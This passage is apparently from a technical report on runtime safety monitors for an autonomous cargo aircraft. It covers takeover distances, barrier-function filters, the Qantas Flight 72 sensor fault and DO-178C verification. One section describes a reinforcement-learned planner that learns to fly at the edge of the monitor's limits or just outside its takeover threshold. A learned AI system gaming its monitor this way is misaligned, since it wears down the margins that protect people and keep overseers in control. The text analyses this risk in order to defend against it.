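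*SOTER*'s version requires known limits on the commands that the untrusted controller could issue, such as the steepest bank that flight control will carry out. The proof also relies on isolation to stop the planner from making one of its premises false.

If the measured position may be wrong by 30 m because of sensing error, the monitor can accept a command only if it passes the test from every place the aircraft might be. Better sensors therefore let the planner fly closer to the boundary.

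Each premise needs evidence. Rowanhill and colleagues want a written specification of every limit, with peer review and the authority's sign-off. For disturbances, they ask for a table of limits supported by published standards and expert review. They would check the aircraft model against a more detailed simulation. They concede that their argument covers only the hazards that the designers have written into the limits.

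A monitor's checks can easily be incomplete. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work has concentrated on local dangers such as collisions and leaving the road. The framework adds checks that a high-level command won't lead the vehicle into a restricted area or use up its remaining budget. The cargo aircraft needs similar limits, because a planner could keep well clear of every hill and still fly too far from the last available runway.

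The safe set may also have to change during a flight, because a minimum altitude that is sensible in cruise would make landing impossible. The designers of Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, therefore specified that it must not activate during landings. They also specified that it must not activate when a subsystem it relies on has failed. They ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements and "do not interfere" second, ahead of preventing collisions.

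If a premise is false, the proof no longer guarantees anything, even if the monitor follows its rule perfectly.

### Calculating the takeover distance

Suppose the cargo aircraft is flying straight at the boundary at 60 m/s. The backup rolls into a 30° bank and turns away without losing height. The takeover distance is the most room this manoeuvre could need under the premises.

In a level turn, the vertical part of the wings' lift supports the aircraft's weight and the horizontal part pulls it round. Balancing the two forces gives the radius of the turn:

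r = v² / (g tan β)

Here v is the speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and β is the bank angle. At 60 m/s and 30°, the turn radius is 636 m. An aircraft heading straight at the boundary must turn 90° to fly parallel to it, and it moves one radius closer during the turn.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 60² ÷ (9.81 × tan 30°) | 636 m |
| Rolling into the bank | 3 s × 60 m/s | 180 m |
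| Delay | 0.2 s × 60 m/s | 12 m |
| Position error | | 30 m |
| **Total in still air** | | **858 m** |
| Wind towards the boundary | 19.8 s × 15 m/s | 298 m |
| **Takeover distance** | | **1,156 m** |

The delay is up to 80 ms for the computer to respond, including the wait for the next check, plus 120 ms for the control surfaces to move. The wind acts during the whole manoeuvre. The quarter turn takes 16.6 s, or 19.8 s with the roll and the delay.

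The sum contains two simplifications. It treats the aircraft as flying straight while it rolls, although it will already have turned by about 8° by the time it reaches full bank. It also stops when the aircraft points parallel to the boundary, although the wind will still be carrying it closer. The aircraft has to turn another 14° before it stops approaching, and it gets about 20 m closer during that turn. If the roll is steady, a calculation that includes both effects gives roughly 1,070 m, so 1,156 m is conservative.

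Some of the assumptions matter much more than others. Changing one at a time has these effects:

| Change | Takeover distance |
|---|---|
| No wind | about 860 m |
| Delay of 1 s instead of 0.2 s | about 1,220 m |
| Position error of 100 m instead of 30 m | about 1,230 m |
| Bank of 45°, with 4.5 s to roll into it | about 890 m |
| Bank of 20°, with 2 s to roll into it | about 1,600 m |
| Speed of 80 m/s | about 1,800 m |

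Speed has the largest effect because the turn radius grows with the square of speed. A few extra milliseconds of computing hardly matter, as long as the monitor finishes. A steeper bank saves a lot of room, but at 45° the wings must produce 41% more lift than in level flight, compared with 15% more at 30°. A heavily loaded aircraft might stall or exceed its structural limits in such a steep turn.

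The distance needed also depends on the approach angle. An aircraft approaching at 30° to the boundary instead of head-on needs only about 340 m, so a monitor that always took over at 1,156 m would act about 800 m too soon. A better monitor would vary its threshold with the aircraft's heading.

Every margin makes a takeover safer but also more likely to be unnecessary. In 1995, researchers working on Auto GCAS had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and start recovering when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a takeover less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment was not a nuisance. On a calm day, the cargo aircraft's monitor would take over about 5 seconds before it had to. The monitor could use the measured wind instead of the worst case, but the designers would have to show that the measurement was reliable and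 that the wind couldn't strengthen much during the turn.

Regulators already use similar calculations for drones. A European operator must define a contingency volume, a strip around the planned flying area that gives a stray drone room to turn back. EASA sizes it by the distance the drone flies during the reaction time and the manoeuvre. According to the UK CAA's guidance, *operational volume ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, a fixed-wing aircraft's turn radius may partly determine the size of the volume.

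Germany's aviation office publishes default formulas that assume a maximum roll of 30° and a reaction time of one second. In *Operational Permit*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe how a company adapted them for an 8 kg aircraft with tilting wings, which could roll to 40° but couldn't climb as steeply as the formulas assumed. They point out that an operator must enlarge the buffer if the aircraft needs more room than the defaults provide, but can argue for a smaller buffer and a larger flying area if it needs less.

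### Computing the recoverable set in advance or in flight

The takeover distance is a simple formula because the boundary is straight and the aircraft has plenty of room to the side. Hills and corners make the calculation harder. In a narrow valley, the aircraft may need to reverse course, which takes a width of at least two turn radii, or 1,272 m, even in still air. In the corner of a permitted area, a turn away from one boundary may take the aircraft across another.

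The designers can compute the recoverable set before the flight and store it, so that the monitor only has to look up the current state. This keeps the monitor's code short and fast. But a table with 50 values for each of the seven numbers in the aircraft's state would have about 780 billion entries, and the designers would have to recompute it whenever the map changed. They can instead use a simpler description of the set that leaves out some recoverable states, which is safe but makes the monitor take over earlier.

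The alternative is to simulate the backup during the flight. At each check, the monitor would:

1. predict where the aircraft will be when the monitor can next act, if it accepts the planner's command;
2. simulate the backup's manoeuvre from there, for example in steps of 0.1 s;
3. compare each simulated position with the boundary and the terrain;
4. check that the manoeuvre ends in a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as a clear circle;
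5. accept the command only if every test succeeds.

Auto GCAS works similarly, comparing a predicted recovery with the terrain plus a buffer. The method doesn't need a huge table, and a new map doesn't require a new analysis of the recoverable set. However, the monitor must do more computation in its time window, and small errors in the model grow over longer predictions. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the aircraft could break a limit between two simulated points. The cargo aircraft covers 7.5 m in 0.1 s with a tailwind, so the designers could add at least a 7.5 m margin to the terrain.

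A single simulation also covers only one possible wind. To account for all possible winds, the monitor can calculate a region that is certain to contain the aircraft at each moment and check the whole region. For some kinds of system, the monitor can calculate the region with one simulation that has twice as many variables, a lower and an upper limit for each number in the state. The region is usually larger than necessary, which again leads to earlier takeovers.

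The two approaches combine well. If the designers work out a large set of safe end states beforehand, the simulation only has to run until the aircraft reaches one of them.

Simulation also makes it easier to offer several escape manoeuvres. The F-16 version of Auto GCAS has only one, but designs for less agile aircraft include three or more. The cargo aircraft's monitor might simulate a left turn, a right turn and a climb, and let the planner continue as long as at least one works. This enlarges the recoverable set. The monitor must store which manoeuvre passed the test, because the backup has to fly that one.

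Separate monitors for separate dangers can conflict. If the aircraft is about to hit a hill and cross a boundary, a system that deals with the most urgent danger first may climb over the hill and cross the boundary. Nagarajan and colleagues say that the safety monitor must always give the switch a single, unambiguous choice. Checking each manoeuvre against all the limits at once is safer, but it makes the monitor more complicated and harder to certify.

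Storing the manoeuvre also allows a less trusted program to design it. If the program fails to find an escape from the aircraft's next position, the aircraft can fly the stored one, which the monitor has already checked in full. The monitor has to verify only the finished manoeuvre, and a simple controller has to be able to follow it.

### Switching to the backup or adjusting the command

The monitor described so far either leaves the planner in charge or replaces it. Switching is simple to understand and test, but it can be abrupt, because a planner that is slightly too close to the boundary loses control completely even if a small correction would have been enough.

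*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a gentler method that mixes the commands of an F-16's main controller and its backup. Far inside the recoverable set, the main controller flies the aircraft alone. The backup's share increases as the aircraft approaches the edge of the set, where the backup has full control.

A control barrier function gives a more precise way to alter a command. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the set where the aircraft should stay, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

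rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

The constant k sets how cautious the filter is. The condition allows h to fall quickly when the aircraft is far from the edge, where h is large, but prevents it from falling once the aircraft reaches the edge, where h is zero. Of the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the original.

For the cargo aircraft, let h be the distance beyond 1,156 m and let k be 0.05 per second. The aircraft may then approach the boundary at no more than 0.05 times h. With no wind, and ignoring the time the aircraft needs to turn, this gives:

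| Distance from the boundary | Highest closing speed | Permitted headings |
|---|---|---|
| 2,356 m or more | 60 m/s or more | Any |
| 2,000 m | 42 m/s | At least 45° away from head-on |
| 1,500 m | 17 m/s | At least 73° away from head-on |
| 1,156 m | 0 | Parallel to the boundary or away from it |

At 2,000 m, the filter leaves a path unchanged if it points 60° away from head-on. If the path points straight at the boundary, the filter turns it by only 45°. An aircraft flying exactly at the limit halves its remaining distance to the 1,156 m line every 14 seconds, so it approaches the line more and more slowly and never crosses it.

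The filter's corrections are small, but they start much earlier than a switch would. On a head-on course, the filter begins to act at 2,356 m, 20 seconds before the aircraft reaches the takeover distance. A larger k would let the planner fly the aircraft closer before the filter acts, but would require a sharper turn.

In this simple example, the aircraft cannot obey the limit exactly on a heading within 28° of head-on, because it would have to turn faster than a 30° bank allows. If it started to turn at 2,356 m, it would exceed the permitted closing speed for several seconds. In still air, it would still be flying parallel to the boundary by the time it was about 1,530 m from the boundary, so no harm would result. The large margin protects the aircraft here. The theorem about barrier functions no longer applies, because it requires every state to have an achievable command that satisfies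 the condition.

Molnar and colleagues ran into a related problem. Their filter could change the aircraft's acceleration, pitch rate and roll rate. When they limited the closing speed according to distance, the limit depended on the aircraft's velocity but not on its bank angle, so the filter did not use roll to meet it. In a simulated approach to a vertical boundary, the filter commanded the aircraft to slow down and stop in mid-air, which an aeroplane can't do.

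They solved this by working backwards through the steps of a turn, a method called backstepping. The filter first calculates a safe turn rate. It then subtracts from h a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the safe and actual turn rates. Since the aircraft has to bank to turn, the filter can now reduce the penalty by rolling. In another simulation, the aircraft pitched up and turned left to avoid other traffic, then turned right to fly along the boundary. The filter kept intervening to the end because the original course lay beyond the boundary.

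However, the proof by Molnar and colleagues assumes that the controls have no limits. They chose settings that kept the commands reasonable in simulation, and they acknowledge that capping excessive commands would invalidate the formal guarantee. This is a serious gap for the cargo aircraft because the 30° bank limit accounts for more than half of the takeover distance. Barrier functions based on a simulated backup avoid the problem because the backup's manoeuvre already respects the limits, but they need more computation.

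Hobbs and colleagues compared switching with barrier filters on a simple model of a car approaching a wall, trying each with a stored set and with simulation. The two switching methods behaved almost identically, while the barrier filters were smoother and slightly more cautious. Only the barrier filter with a stored set needed no backup controller, but they still recommend one in case the filter can't find an acceptable command. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that use AI, also calls for such a fallback, and for fresh estimates of the machine's state with justified error limits.

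For the cargo aircraft, the best choice is probably a switch, with a barrier filter in front of it if takeovers are too frequent. The safety argument would depend only on the switch. The filter would only make takeovers rarer, and an error in it would be no worse than an error by the planner, because the monitor would check the result either way, so the developers could arguably build the filter to the planner's lower assurance level.

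### Giving control back to the planner

The proof doesn't require the backup to return control to the planner. The aircraft would be safe if the backup kept control for the rest of the flight after its first takeover, but a single bad path would then make the delivery fail.

Under the simplest policy, the monitor returns control to the planner as soon as the planner's command passes the test again. This can cause chattering, in which control switches back and forth many times a minute. At the takeover distance, the backup might turn the aircraft by a degree or two, after which the planner's command becomes acceptable and the planner turns back towards the boundary. The aircraft would remain recoverable, but the switching would wear out the actuators and keep the aircraft at the edge of the recoverable set.

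Designers can prevent this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. In *SOTER*, the backup returns control only in a smaller region, from which no command could take the robot out of the recoverable set within two monitoring periods. The designers must also show that the backup always eventually brings the robot into this region, since otherwise the main controller might never regain control.

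Two periods on the cargo aircraft last only 100 ms, which is too short to be useful. Suppose the designers want the planner to have control for at least 10 seconds after each return, long enough to produce ten new paths. In the worst case, the aircraft flies straight at the boundary with the wind behind it, at 75 m/s. The backup should therefore keep control until the aircraft is 750 m beyond the takeover distance, or 1,906 m from the boundary. After a takeover in the worst wind, the aircraft flies away from the boundary at only 45 m/s, so it may need more than 40 seconds to reach that distance.

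The planner should regain control only if there is enough distance, the aircraft is flying steadily, and the planner's latest path is recent and passes the monitor's test. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain and then returns control to the pilot, who can see what went wrong. A learned planner may repeat its mistake, as it might after a restart.

The aircraft could then repeatedly turn back towards the boundary until its fuel ran low. As with restarts, the monitor prevents this by counting the takeovers and leaving the backup in charge after the second or third. The backup would then fly to a landing site, or circle until a remote operator chose another route. Some designs go further and don't return control until a person has supervised a restart of the computer. That might suit a takeover caused by a software fault, but it wouldn't be needed after one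 caused by an unexpectedly strong wind.

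## Dangerous cases that a correctly working monitor misses

The proof that the monitor keeps the aircraft safe holds for any planner, but it rests on five premises about the aircraft and its surroundings. If one of them is false, the aircraft can still crash even though the monitor follows its rule exactly. In *AFE 87* (2020), an Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) project team from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and other organisations concluded that monitors of this kind could keep a learned system safe enough if they can detect and intercept bad behaviour in time.

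### Dangers that nobody wrote into the limits

The designers don't have to list the planner's failures, but they do have to list the dangers. Suppose the monitor checks only terrain and the boundary. It would approve all of these paths:

- a long detour around the hills that uses up the fuel reserve
- a climb through an altitude that air traffic control has given to another aircraft
- a perfect approach to the left of two parallel runways, when the controller assigned the right one

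A landing on the wrong runway is especially hard to catch, because the monitor has to relax its terrain limit for any landing and the wrong runway is as flat and clear on the map as the right one.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that designers can build a monitor to check a learned function's output without knowing how the function works, but they have to define what a safe output is. The paper also doubts that a monitor can detect all of a learned function's failure conditions under all operating conditions, which is necessary for the function to have a lower assurance level. The monitor's proof resolves this doubt for hills and boundaries, but not for a danger that breaks none of the limits.

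The obvious remedy is to add rules, but each rule also gives the monitor something new to be wrong about:

| New rule | What the monitor now has to know | How it could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep enough fuel to reach a runway with the reserve intact | Fuel on board, fuel consumption, wind and which runways are open | The nearest runway has closed since take-off |
| Stay within the air traffic clearance | The current clearance, in a form that a program can read | A controller changes it by radio and nobody enters the change |
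| Land only on the assigned runway | Which runway that is and exactly where it lies | The controller switches runways during the approach |

The fuel rule is simple to state, but it requires more trusted data. If the nearest open runway is 108 km away, the flight there takes 30 minutes in still air but 40 minutes against a 15 m/s headwind. With that headwind, the monitor has to divert the aircraft while the aircraft still has 40 minutes of fuel plus the reserve. The monitor therefore needs a fuel gauge and a list of open runways that are as trustworthy as its terrain map.

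Each new rule can also conflict with the others, as the terrain and boundary limits can. Three rules form three pairs and ten form 45, so the designers need an order of priority and tests for each combination. The monitor's check already takes 2 ms of its 5 ms window, and six more rules at 0.5 ms each would fill the rest. Fenn and colleagues warn that extra monitoring makes the monitor more complex and harder to verify, so a long enough list of rules would remove the main reason for keeping it small.

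The monitor can replace much of its list of things to avoid with a description of where the aircraft is allowed to be. Before the flight, people draw a corridor with upper and lower height limits and a single approach path at the end. One geometric check that the aircraft is inside the corridor then covers terrain, towns, restricted airspace and the wrong runway. The check stays the same size however many dangers people considered when they drew the corridor. With a fuel rule added, this is probably the best design for a monitor that has to stay small.

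People still need a list of dangers to draw the corridor, but they can work through it on the ground without time pressure. The corridor also doesn't protect against anything that moves or appears inside it, such as another aircraft, a thunderstorm or a truck on the runway, so those dangers need their own sensors and rules. Narrowing the corridor leaves the planner less to decide, and if the corridor is narrow enough, the planner does little more than follow a stored route.

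### Wrong data that reach both the monitor and the planner

Suppose a navigation error places the aircraft 600 m further from the boundary than it really is. The planner proposes a path that seems to leave plenty of room, and the monitor approves it because it uses the same position. The monitor takes over when it calculates that the boundary is 1,156 m away, but the true distance is 556 m. The backup's turn needs more than 700 m even in still air, so the aircraft crosses the boundary although every program has worked correctly.

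A second source of data, such as a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, can reveal the error. If the map puts the ground 400 m below the aircraft's supposed position and the altimeter measures 250 m, either the position or the map must be wrong. This comparison works well over hills, but over a plain or the sea the altimeter would read much the same at any position.

Designers disagree about whether the monitor should have its own sensors. Fenn and colleagues describe a design in which a separate channel detects conditions known to make the learned function unreliable, such as poor light. They also cite critics who argue that the monitor should use the main system's sensors because they will surely be better. If the cargo aircraft's monitor relied only on an independent position source accurate to 300 m instead of 30 m, the takeover distance would grow from 1,156 m to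 1,426 m. It makes more sense to use the accurate source for the calculation and the coarse one to check it.

Designers might also save work by giving the monitor data that the planner's software has already cleaned up. A bug in the cleaning software could then mislead both the planner and the monitor. Fenn and colleagues point out that this software would therefore need the monitor's assurance level.

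When two sources disagree, the monitor can't tell which is wrong. A third source allows a vote, a method airliners have used for decades. Voting is usually very reliable, but it needs rules for when to reject a source, what to use in the meantime and when to trust the source again. Those rules led to more than a hundred people being injured on one flight.

### Qantas Flight 72

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 303 passengers and 12 crew from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the flight control computers had commanded the dive to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not close to stalling.

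The aircraft had three units that supplied data such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When this angle gets too large, the computers lower the nose to keep the wing from stalling. At 12:40 local time, unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes, labelled as valid. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took manual control. Warnings sounded for both a stall and excessive speed, and the crew received no message instructing them to switch off the faulty data.

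Two minutes after the spikes began, the aircraft pitched down to 8.4° below level. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. The dive threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously. A second, smaller dive followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

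#### The gap in the check

For most measurements, the computers used the middle one of the three values, so a single bad unit could do little harm. Angle of attack was an exception. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors could misread in the same way and outvote the correct one. Airbus therefore used a different procedure:

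1. The computers read all three angles 25 times a second and normally used the average of 1 and 2.
2. If 1 or 2 was too far from the middle value, they kept using the last good figure for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a value stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next values of 1 and 2 without first comparing them with the third.

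This procedure could handle a single spike, a steady drift or a permanent jump, but not a short spike followed by another that was present 1.2 seconds after the first began. Before the first dive, the second spike gave an angle of 50.6° while sensor 2 correctly gave 2.3°. The average was about 26°, so two protective functions moved the elevators 10° nose-down. The computers also limited how fast the average could change, which normally smoothed out sudden jumps. After the spike, this limit made the false average fall slowly, which prolonged the dive.

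Redundancy didn't help. The aircraft had three primary flight control computers, each with a command channel and a monitoring channel. The two channels had separate processors and software written by different teams, but both teams had worked from the same specification, so both channels followed the same flawed procedure. The channels eventually disagreed, but only because they read the sensors at slightly different moments. Control of the elevators then passed from the first computer to the second, which had the same flaw.

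#### Why the safety assessment missed it

The software met the most demanding level of its time. In its safety assessment, Airbus had considered a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract and classed it as hazardous. Airbus found only one way this could happen, which was for two units to give wrong angles at the same time, and put the probability of that below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Airbus had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the procedure could cope with them. The manufacturer of the units had not identified repeated spikes as a possible failure.

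The 1.2-second rule was a late correction. During a test flight in December 1991, an earlier version of the procedure had rejected the only correct sensor because the other two were temporarily wrong. Engineers redesigned the procedure, and the new version passed its reviews, simulations and tests.

Flight 72 was the only known case of this flaw in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate the ATSB found to be within the certification limit for a hazardous failure. The faulty unit had produced similar spikes for half an hour in 2006 without affecting the flight path. Investigators never established what triggered the spikes. Airbus removed the 1.2-second rule and added a check that rejects a unit if its values keep oscillating.

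#### What it means for the cargo aircraft

The Airbus computers did a job similar to that of a run-time assurance monitor by overriding the pilot to keep the aircraft within safe limits. The cargo aircraft's monitor could easily have the same weakness. If it kept using the last good position for 1.2 seconds after a bad reading, the aircraft would fly 72 m in that time, more than twice the 30 m allowed for position error. The monitor also has timers for old messages, a count of takeovers and conditions for returning control. Each creates another moment at which the program changes mode.

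The ATSB recommends that, where practicable, designers examine the effects of different input values in every mode, especially during transitions between modes. It acknowledges that this would be difficult for a whole complex system. Such an examination is much more realistic for a monitor with a few rules, which is another reason to keep the number of rules small.

The design of the Airbus protections also limited the harm. They could move the elevators only about 10°, and they had much less effect near the ground, so the ATSB considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft. The designers of the cargo aircraft should also assess how much harm a false takeover could do, since an unnecessary 30° turn that is harmless over open country could be fatal in a narrow valley.

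### When the backup can't fly the escape

The monitor relies on a model of how the aircraft turns, and ice can make that model wrong. Suppose the aircraft flies at 60 m/s and normally stalls at 45 m/s in level flight. In the backup's 30° bank, the wings need 15% more lift, which raises the stalling speed to 48 m/s. If ice reduces the wings' maximum lift by 30%, the stalling speed in the turn rises to 58 m/s. That leaves a margin of only 2 m/s, so a modest gust could make the aircraft stall during the escape turn.

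A cautious backup might limit the bank to 20° in these conditions, but it would then need about 1,600 m to turn away in the worst wind. A monitor that still took over at 1,156 m would be more than 400 m too late. Wing damage or a jammed control surface could also make the takeover too late.

Ice buildup can shrink the recoverable set during flight. An aircraft heading for the boundary from 1,300 m away may be recoverable, but with a few more minutes of ice buildup it may be unrecoverable from the same position. The proof assumes that the set stays the same from one check to the next, so it can't rule out the aircraft becoming unrecoverable between checks.

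The monitor could compare the aircraft's behaviour with the model and use a larger takeover distance when they differ. In straight flight this comparison would reveal little about how well the aircraft can turn, though needing unusually high power to hold 60 m/s might suggest ice. It is safer to use the 1,600 m distance whenever the temperature and moisture make icing possible, even before ice has formed. Sudden damage cannot be predicted this way, so the designers can only leave some margin for it.

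#### An aircraft can't stop and wait

The backup can circle in a clear area, but if the aircraft loses its position data and circles at a constant bank, wind can carry it out of that area. A 15 m/s wind moves the circle 900 m every minute, so after ten minutes the aircraft is 9 km from the area that the designers knew to be clear.

Some states have no safe fallback. Suppose the only engine fails 600 m above the ground and the aircraft can glide 10 m for every metre it descends. It can glide at most 6 km in still air, and less if it has to turn. If there is nowhere to land within that distance, neither the planner nor the backup can prevent a crash. The designers could require the aircraft to stay within gliding distance of open ground, but this would rule out many useful routes. Otherwise, they have to accept the risk and show that engine failures are rare enough.

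AVSI says that developers must show that a simplified backup is sufficient for all anticipated operating scenarios. This requirement is sensible, but it still depends on the list of dangers, because developers cannot test the backup in a scenario they have not anticipated.

#### Too little time for a human

A remote operator may not respond in time to a fault that the monitor misses, especially without a procedure for it. The three known cases of the Airbus data fault give some idea of how long people need. In 2006 the crew took 30 minutes to switch off the faulty air data. On Flight 72 the crew had two minutes before the first dive, and the ATSB concluded that most crews could not reasonably have found the right action in that time. By the third case, in December 2008, Airbus had issued a procedure for this fault, and the crew switched off the data in 28 seconds.

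Even that fast, well-prepared response would be too slow near the boundary, because the cargo aircraft flies 1,680 m in 28 seconds, further than the takeover distance. Those pilots were also in the cockpit, whereas a remote operator has to notice an alert and understand the situation through a data link. The operator can choose a landing site while the backup circles, but the backup has to avoid the hill by itself.

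### A planner that keeps flying at the edge

The monitor allows any path from which the aircraft can still recover, however close it comes to the limit. If reinforcement learning rewards short flights and the simulator includes the monitor, the planner may learn to fly towards the boundary and rely on the backup to turn the aircraft. Developers can penalise takeovers during training, but the planner may then learn to fly just outside the distance at which the backup takes over.

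Flying near the edge of what the monitor allows makes every other weakness more dangerous. Suppose gusts stronger than the assumed 15 m/s occur at random. An aircraft that spends half its time near the edge is 50 times as likely to be there when a gust hits as one that spends 1% of its time there, but under the monitor's rule, both count as equally safe.

Repeated takeovers would also leave the backup flying the aircraft about 80% of the time, if the planner keeps control for at least 10 seconds after each return and the backup keeps it for about 40 seconds after each takeover. The backup would then have to deal with traffic, weather and air traffic control far more often than its designers intended. Fenn and colleagues ask designers to compare how often the backup will have to operate with how often they will accept the learned function failing.

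Leaving the backup in charge after the third takeover stops the cycle, but only within one flight. If the count resets before each take-off, a planner that causes two takeovers on every flight will never reach the limit. The operator should therefore also count takeovers across the fleet and ground the planner if they become too frequent. Recording how much time each aircraft spends close to the takeover distance would also help, since it can reveal a problem before any takeover.

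### Margins that leave the planner no room

Larger margins would reduce many of these risks, but they would also leave the planner less room to fly. Suppose the aircraft must follow a corridor 3 km wide. If the monitor takes over within 1,156 m of either side, whatever the heading, the planner has a strip only 688 m wide. After a takeover, the backup returns control only when the aircraft is at least 1,906 m from both sides, so the planner would never regain control unless the corridor were at least 3.8 km wide.

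The designers could recover much of this space by varying the takeover distance with the aircraft's heading and the measured wind. But shortening the distance in calm weather would remove an allowance that can also cover other errors. On a calm day, the 298 m allowed for wind could absorb a position error about ten times as large as the designers assumed.

Fenn and colleagues raise a similar objection to a 2022 proposal that self-driving cars accept more uncertainty from a learned function when the situation seems less risky. A principle of fail-safe design in aviation is to keep margins for undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions. Anyone who reduces a margin has to show that the smaller one is still safe in all foreseeable conditions. Fenn and colleagues add that small reductions by airports, air traffic services and others can accumulate until the whole system is much riskier than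 the one the authorities approved.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to make a monitor less cautious without giving up its guarantee. They start from Perception Simplex, a system for cars in which a conventional program finds obstacles in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The program is certain to detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, so the designers can calculate a maximum safe speed. If the car's learned software misses an obstacle, the monitor brakes the car to a stop.

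Perception Simplex can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may stop for a car parked safely to one side. Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the monitor and the learned software. When the monitor rejects a command, it can report which limits the command broke and request another. It can also use the learned software's estimate of where the lanes are. The monitor still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane.

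#### Conditions for staying safe

Asking for another command adds no new danger, because the monitor checks the new command too and brakes if it fails. Using a learned output inside the monitor is riskier, and Bansal and colleagues allow it only in some cases:

| Relation of the learned output to the function being monitored | May the monitor use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feeds the other | Yes | A fault in the monitored function can't reach the monitor through it |
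| It feeds the monitored function | No | One fault could mislead both the function and the monitor |
| The monitored function feeds it | No | This would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover |

Lane detection and obstacle detection count as independent under this definition because neither uses the other's result. The guarantee covers failures of obstacle detection alone. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes.

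The definition allows two functions to count as independent even if they use the same sensors, which is a weakness. In the experiments, one learned driving model detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. A confusing image might therefore cause both detections to fail, which is the shared-data problem again. Bansal and colleagues assume that no sensor fails and that all obstacles are stationary, and test only cases with correct lane detection.

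They do calculate what happens if both functions fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes unsafe driving directly, f₂ the probability that an obstacle-detection fault does so when nothing stops it, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. The probability of unsafe driving is then:

- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no monitor

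Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but its size depends entirely on the three values. If f₁ is 0.1 and the other two are 0.9, the probabilities are 10%, 83% and 91%. The monitor would then lose most of its benefit just when both learned functions had failed.

#### Measured gains

The main tests used a driving simulator and ten runs for each arrangement. Bansal and colleagues made the learned software miss a stationary obstacle, first in the car's own lane and then beside it:

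| Arrangement | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | Collided in every run | Finished every run, in 10.5 s on average |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, but never finished | No collisions, finished 10% of runs |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane data | No collisions, but never finished | No collisions, finished 70% of runs |

Using the lanes therefore removed most of the unnecessary stops, though the successful runs still took about 15 seconds. The driving model could not accept limits from the monitor, so Bansal and colleagues tested the limits separately with a different planner and simulator. In that test, the car got past the obstacle and finished in 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both parts together.

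#### What the cargo aircraft could use

A flight planner's monitor could use very few learned outputs under these conditions. Most learned information about the surroundings, such as the positions of other aircraft, would feed the planner, so the monitor couldn't use it. A learned ice detector that the planner doesn't use might qualify, but a false "no ice" could still lead to a late takeover. The designers could avoid this by letting the detector increase the takeover distance but never reduce it. A mistake could then cause an early takeover, but not a later one than would happen without the detector.

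Requesting another path looks more useful. The planner takes about a second to produce one, and with a tailwind the aircraft covers up to 75 m in that time. The monitor could send its limits to the planner at 1,231 m and still take over at 1,156 m if no acceptable path had arrived. The planner would have to be able to use those limits, and the monitor must never wait for its reply.

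## Verifying the monitor and estimating the remaining failure rate

The takeover rule keeps the cargo aircraft safe only if the monitor's program applies it correctly. Engineers can check this program far more thoroughly than the planner, because people write its requirements and the program is short. But no feasible amount of testing can show that it meets a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so the final estimate depends partly on a judgement about how likely the monitor is to contain any dangerous fault.

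### What level A requires of the monitor

DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software such as the monitor, and requires someone other than the developer to check 30 of them.

Many of the objectives cover the steps from requirements to machine code. Engineers start with high-level requirements, such as "reject any path that would leave the aircraft without a safe escape turn". They refine these into low-level requirements that a programmer can work from, then into source code, and finally into machine code. At each step, they must show that the new description matches the previous one. At level A, they must also account for any machine code the compiler added that doesn't correspond to anything in the source.

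Engineers write the tests from the requirements and measure how much of the program the tests exercise. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the monitor accepts a path if it is recent and at least one of three escape manoeuvres is clear. Those four conditions have 16 combinations, but five well-chosen tests achieve MC/DC.

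The five tests check the logic but barely check the calculation of whether a manoeuvre is clear, because positions, speeds and winds can take far too many values to try. A mathematical proof can cover all those values at once. DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never confirms a property that might be false. Applicants must justify every assumption, and they must still run tests on the real computer.

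The monitor is practical to verify because it is small. Engineers could test all 16 combinations of four true-or-false conditions, but 40 such conditions have about a trillion combinations. A reviewer can read a few thousand lines of code closely, and automatic proof tools often fail or run out of time on large programs.

### Generating the monitor from a specification

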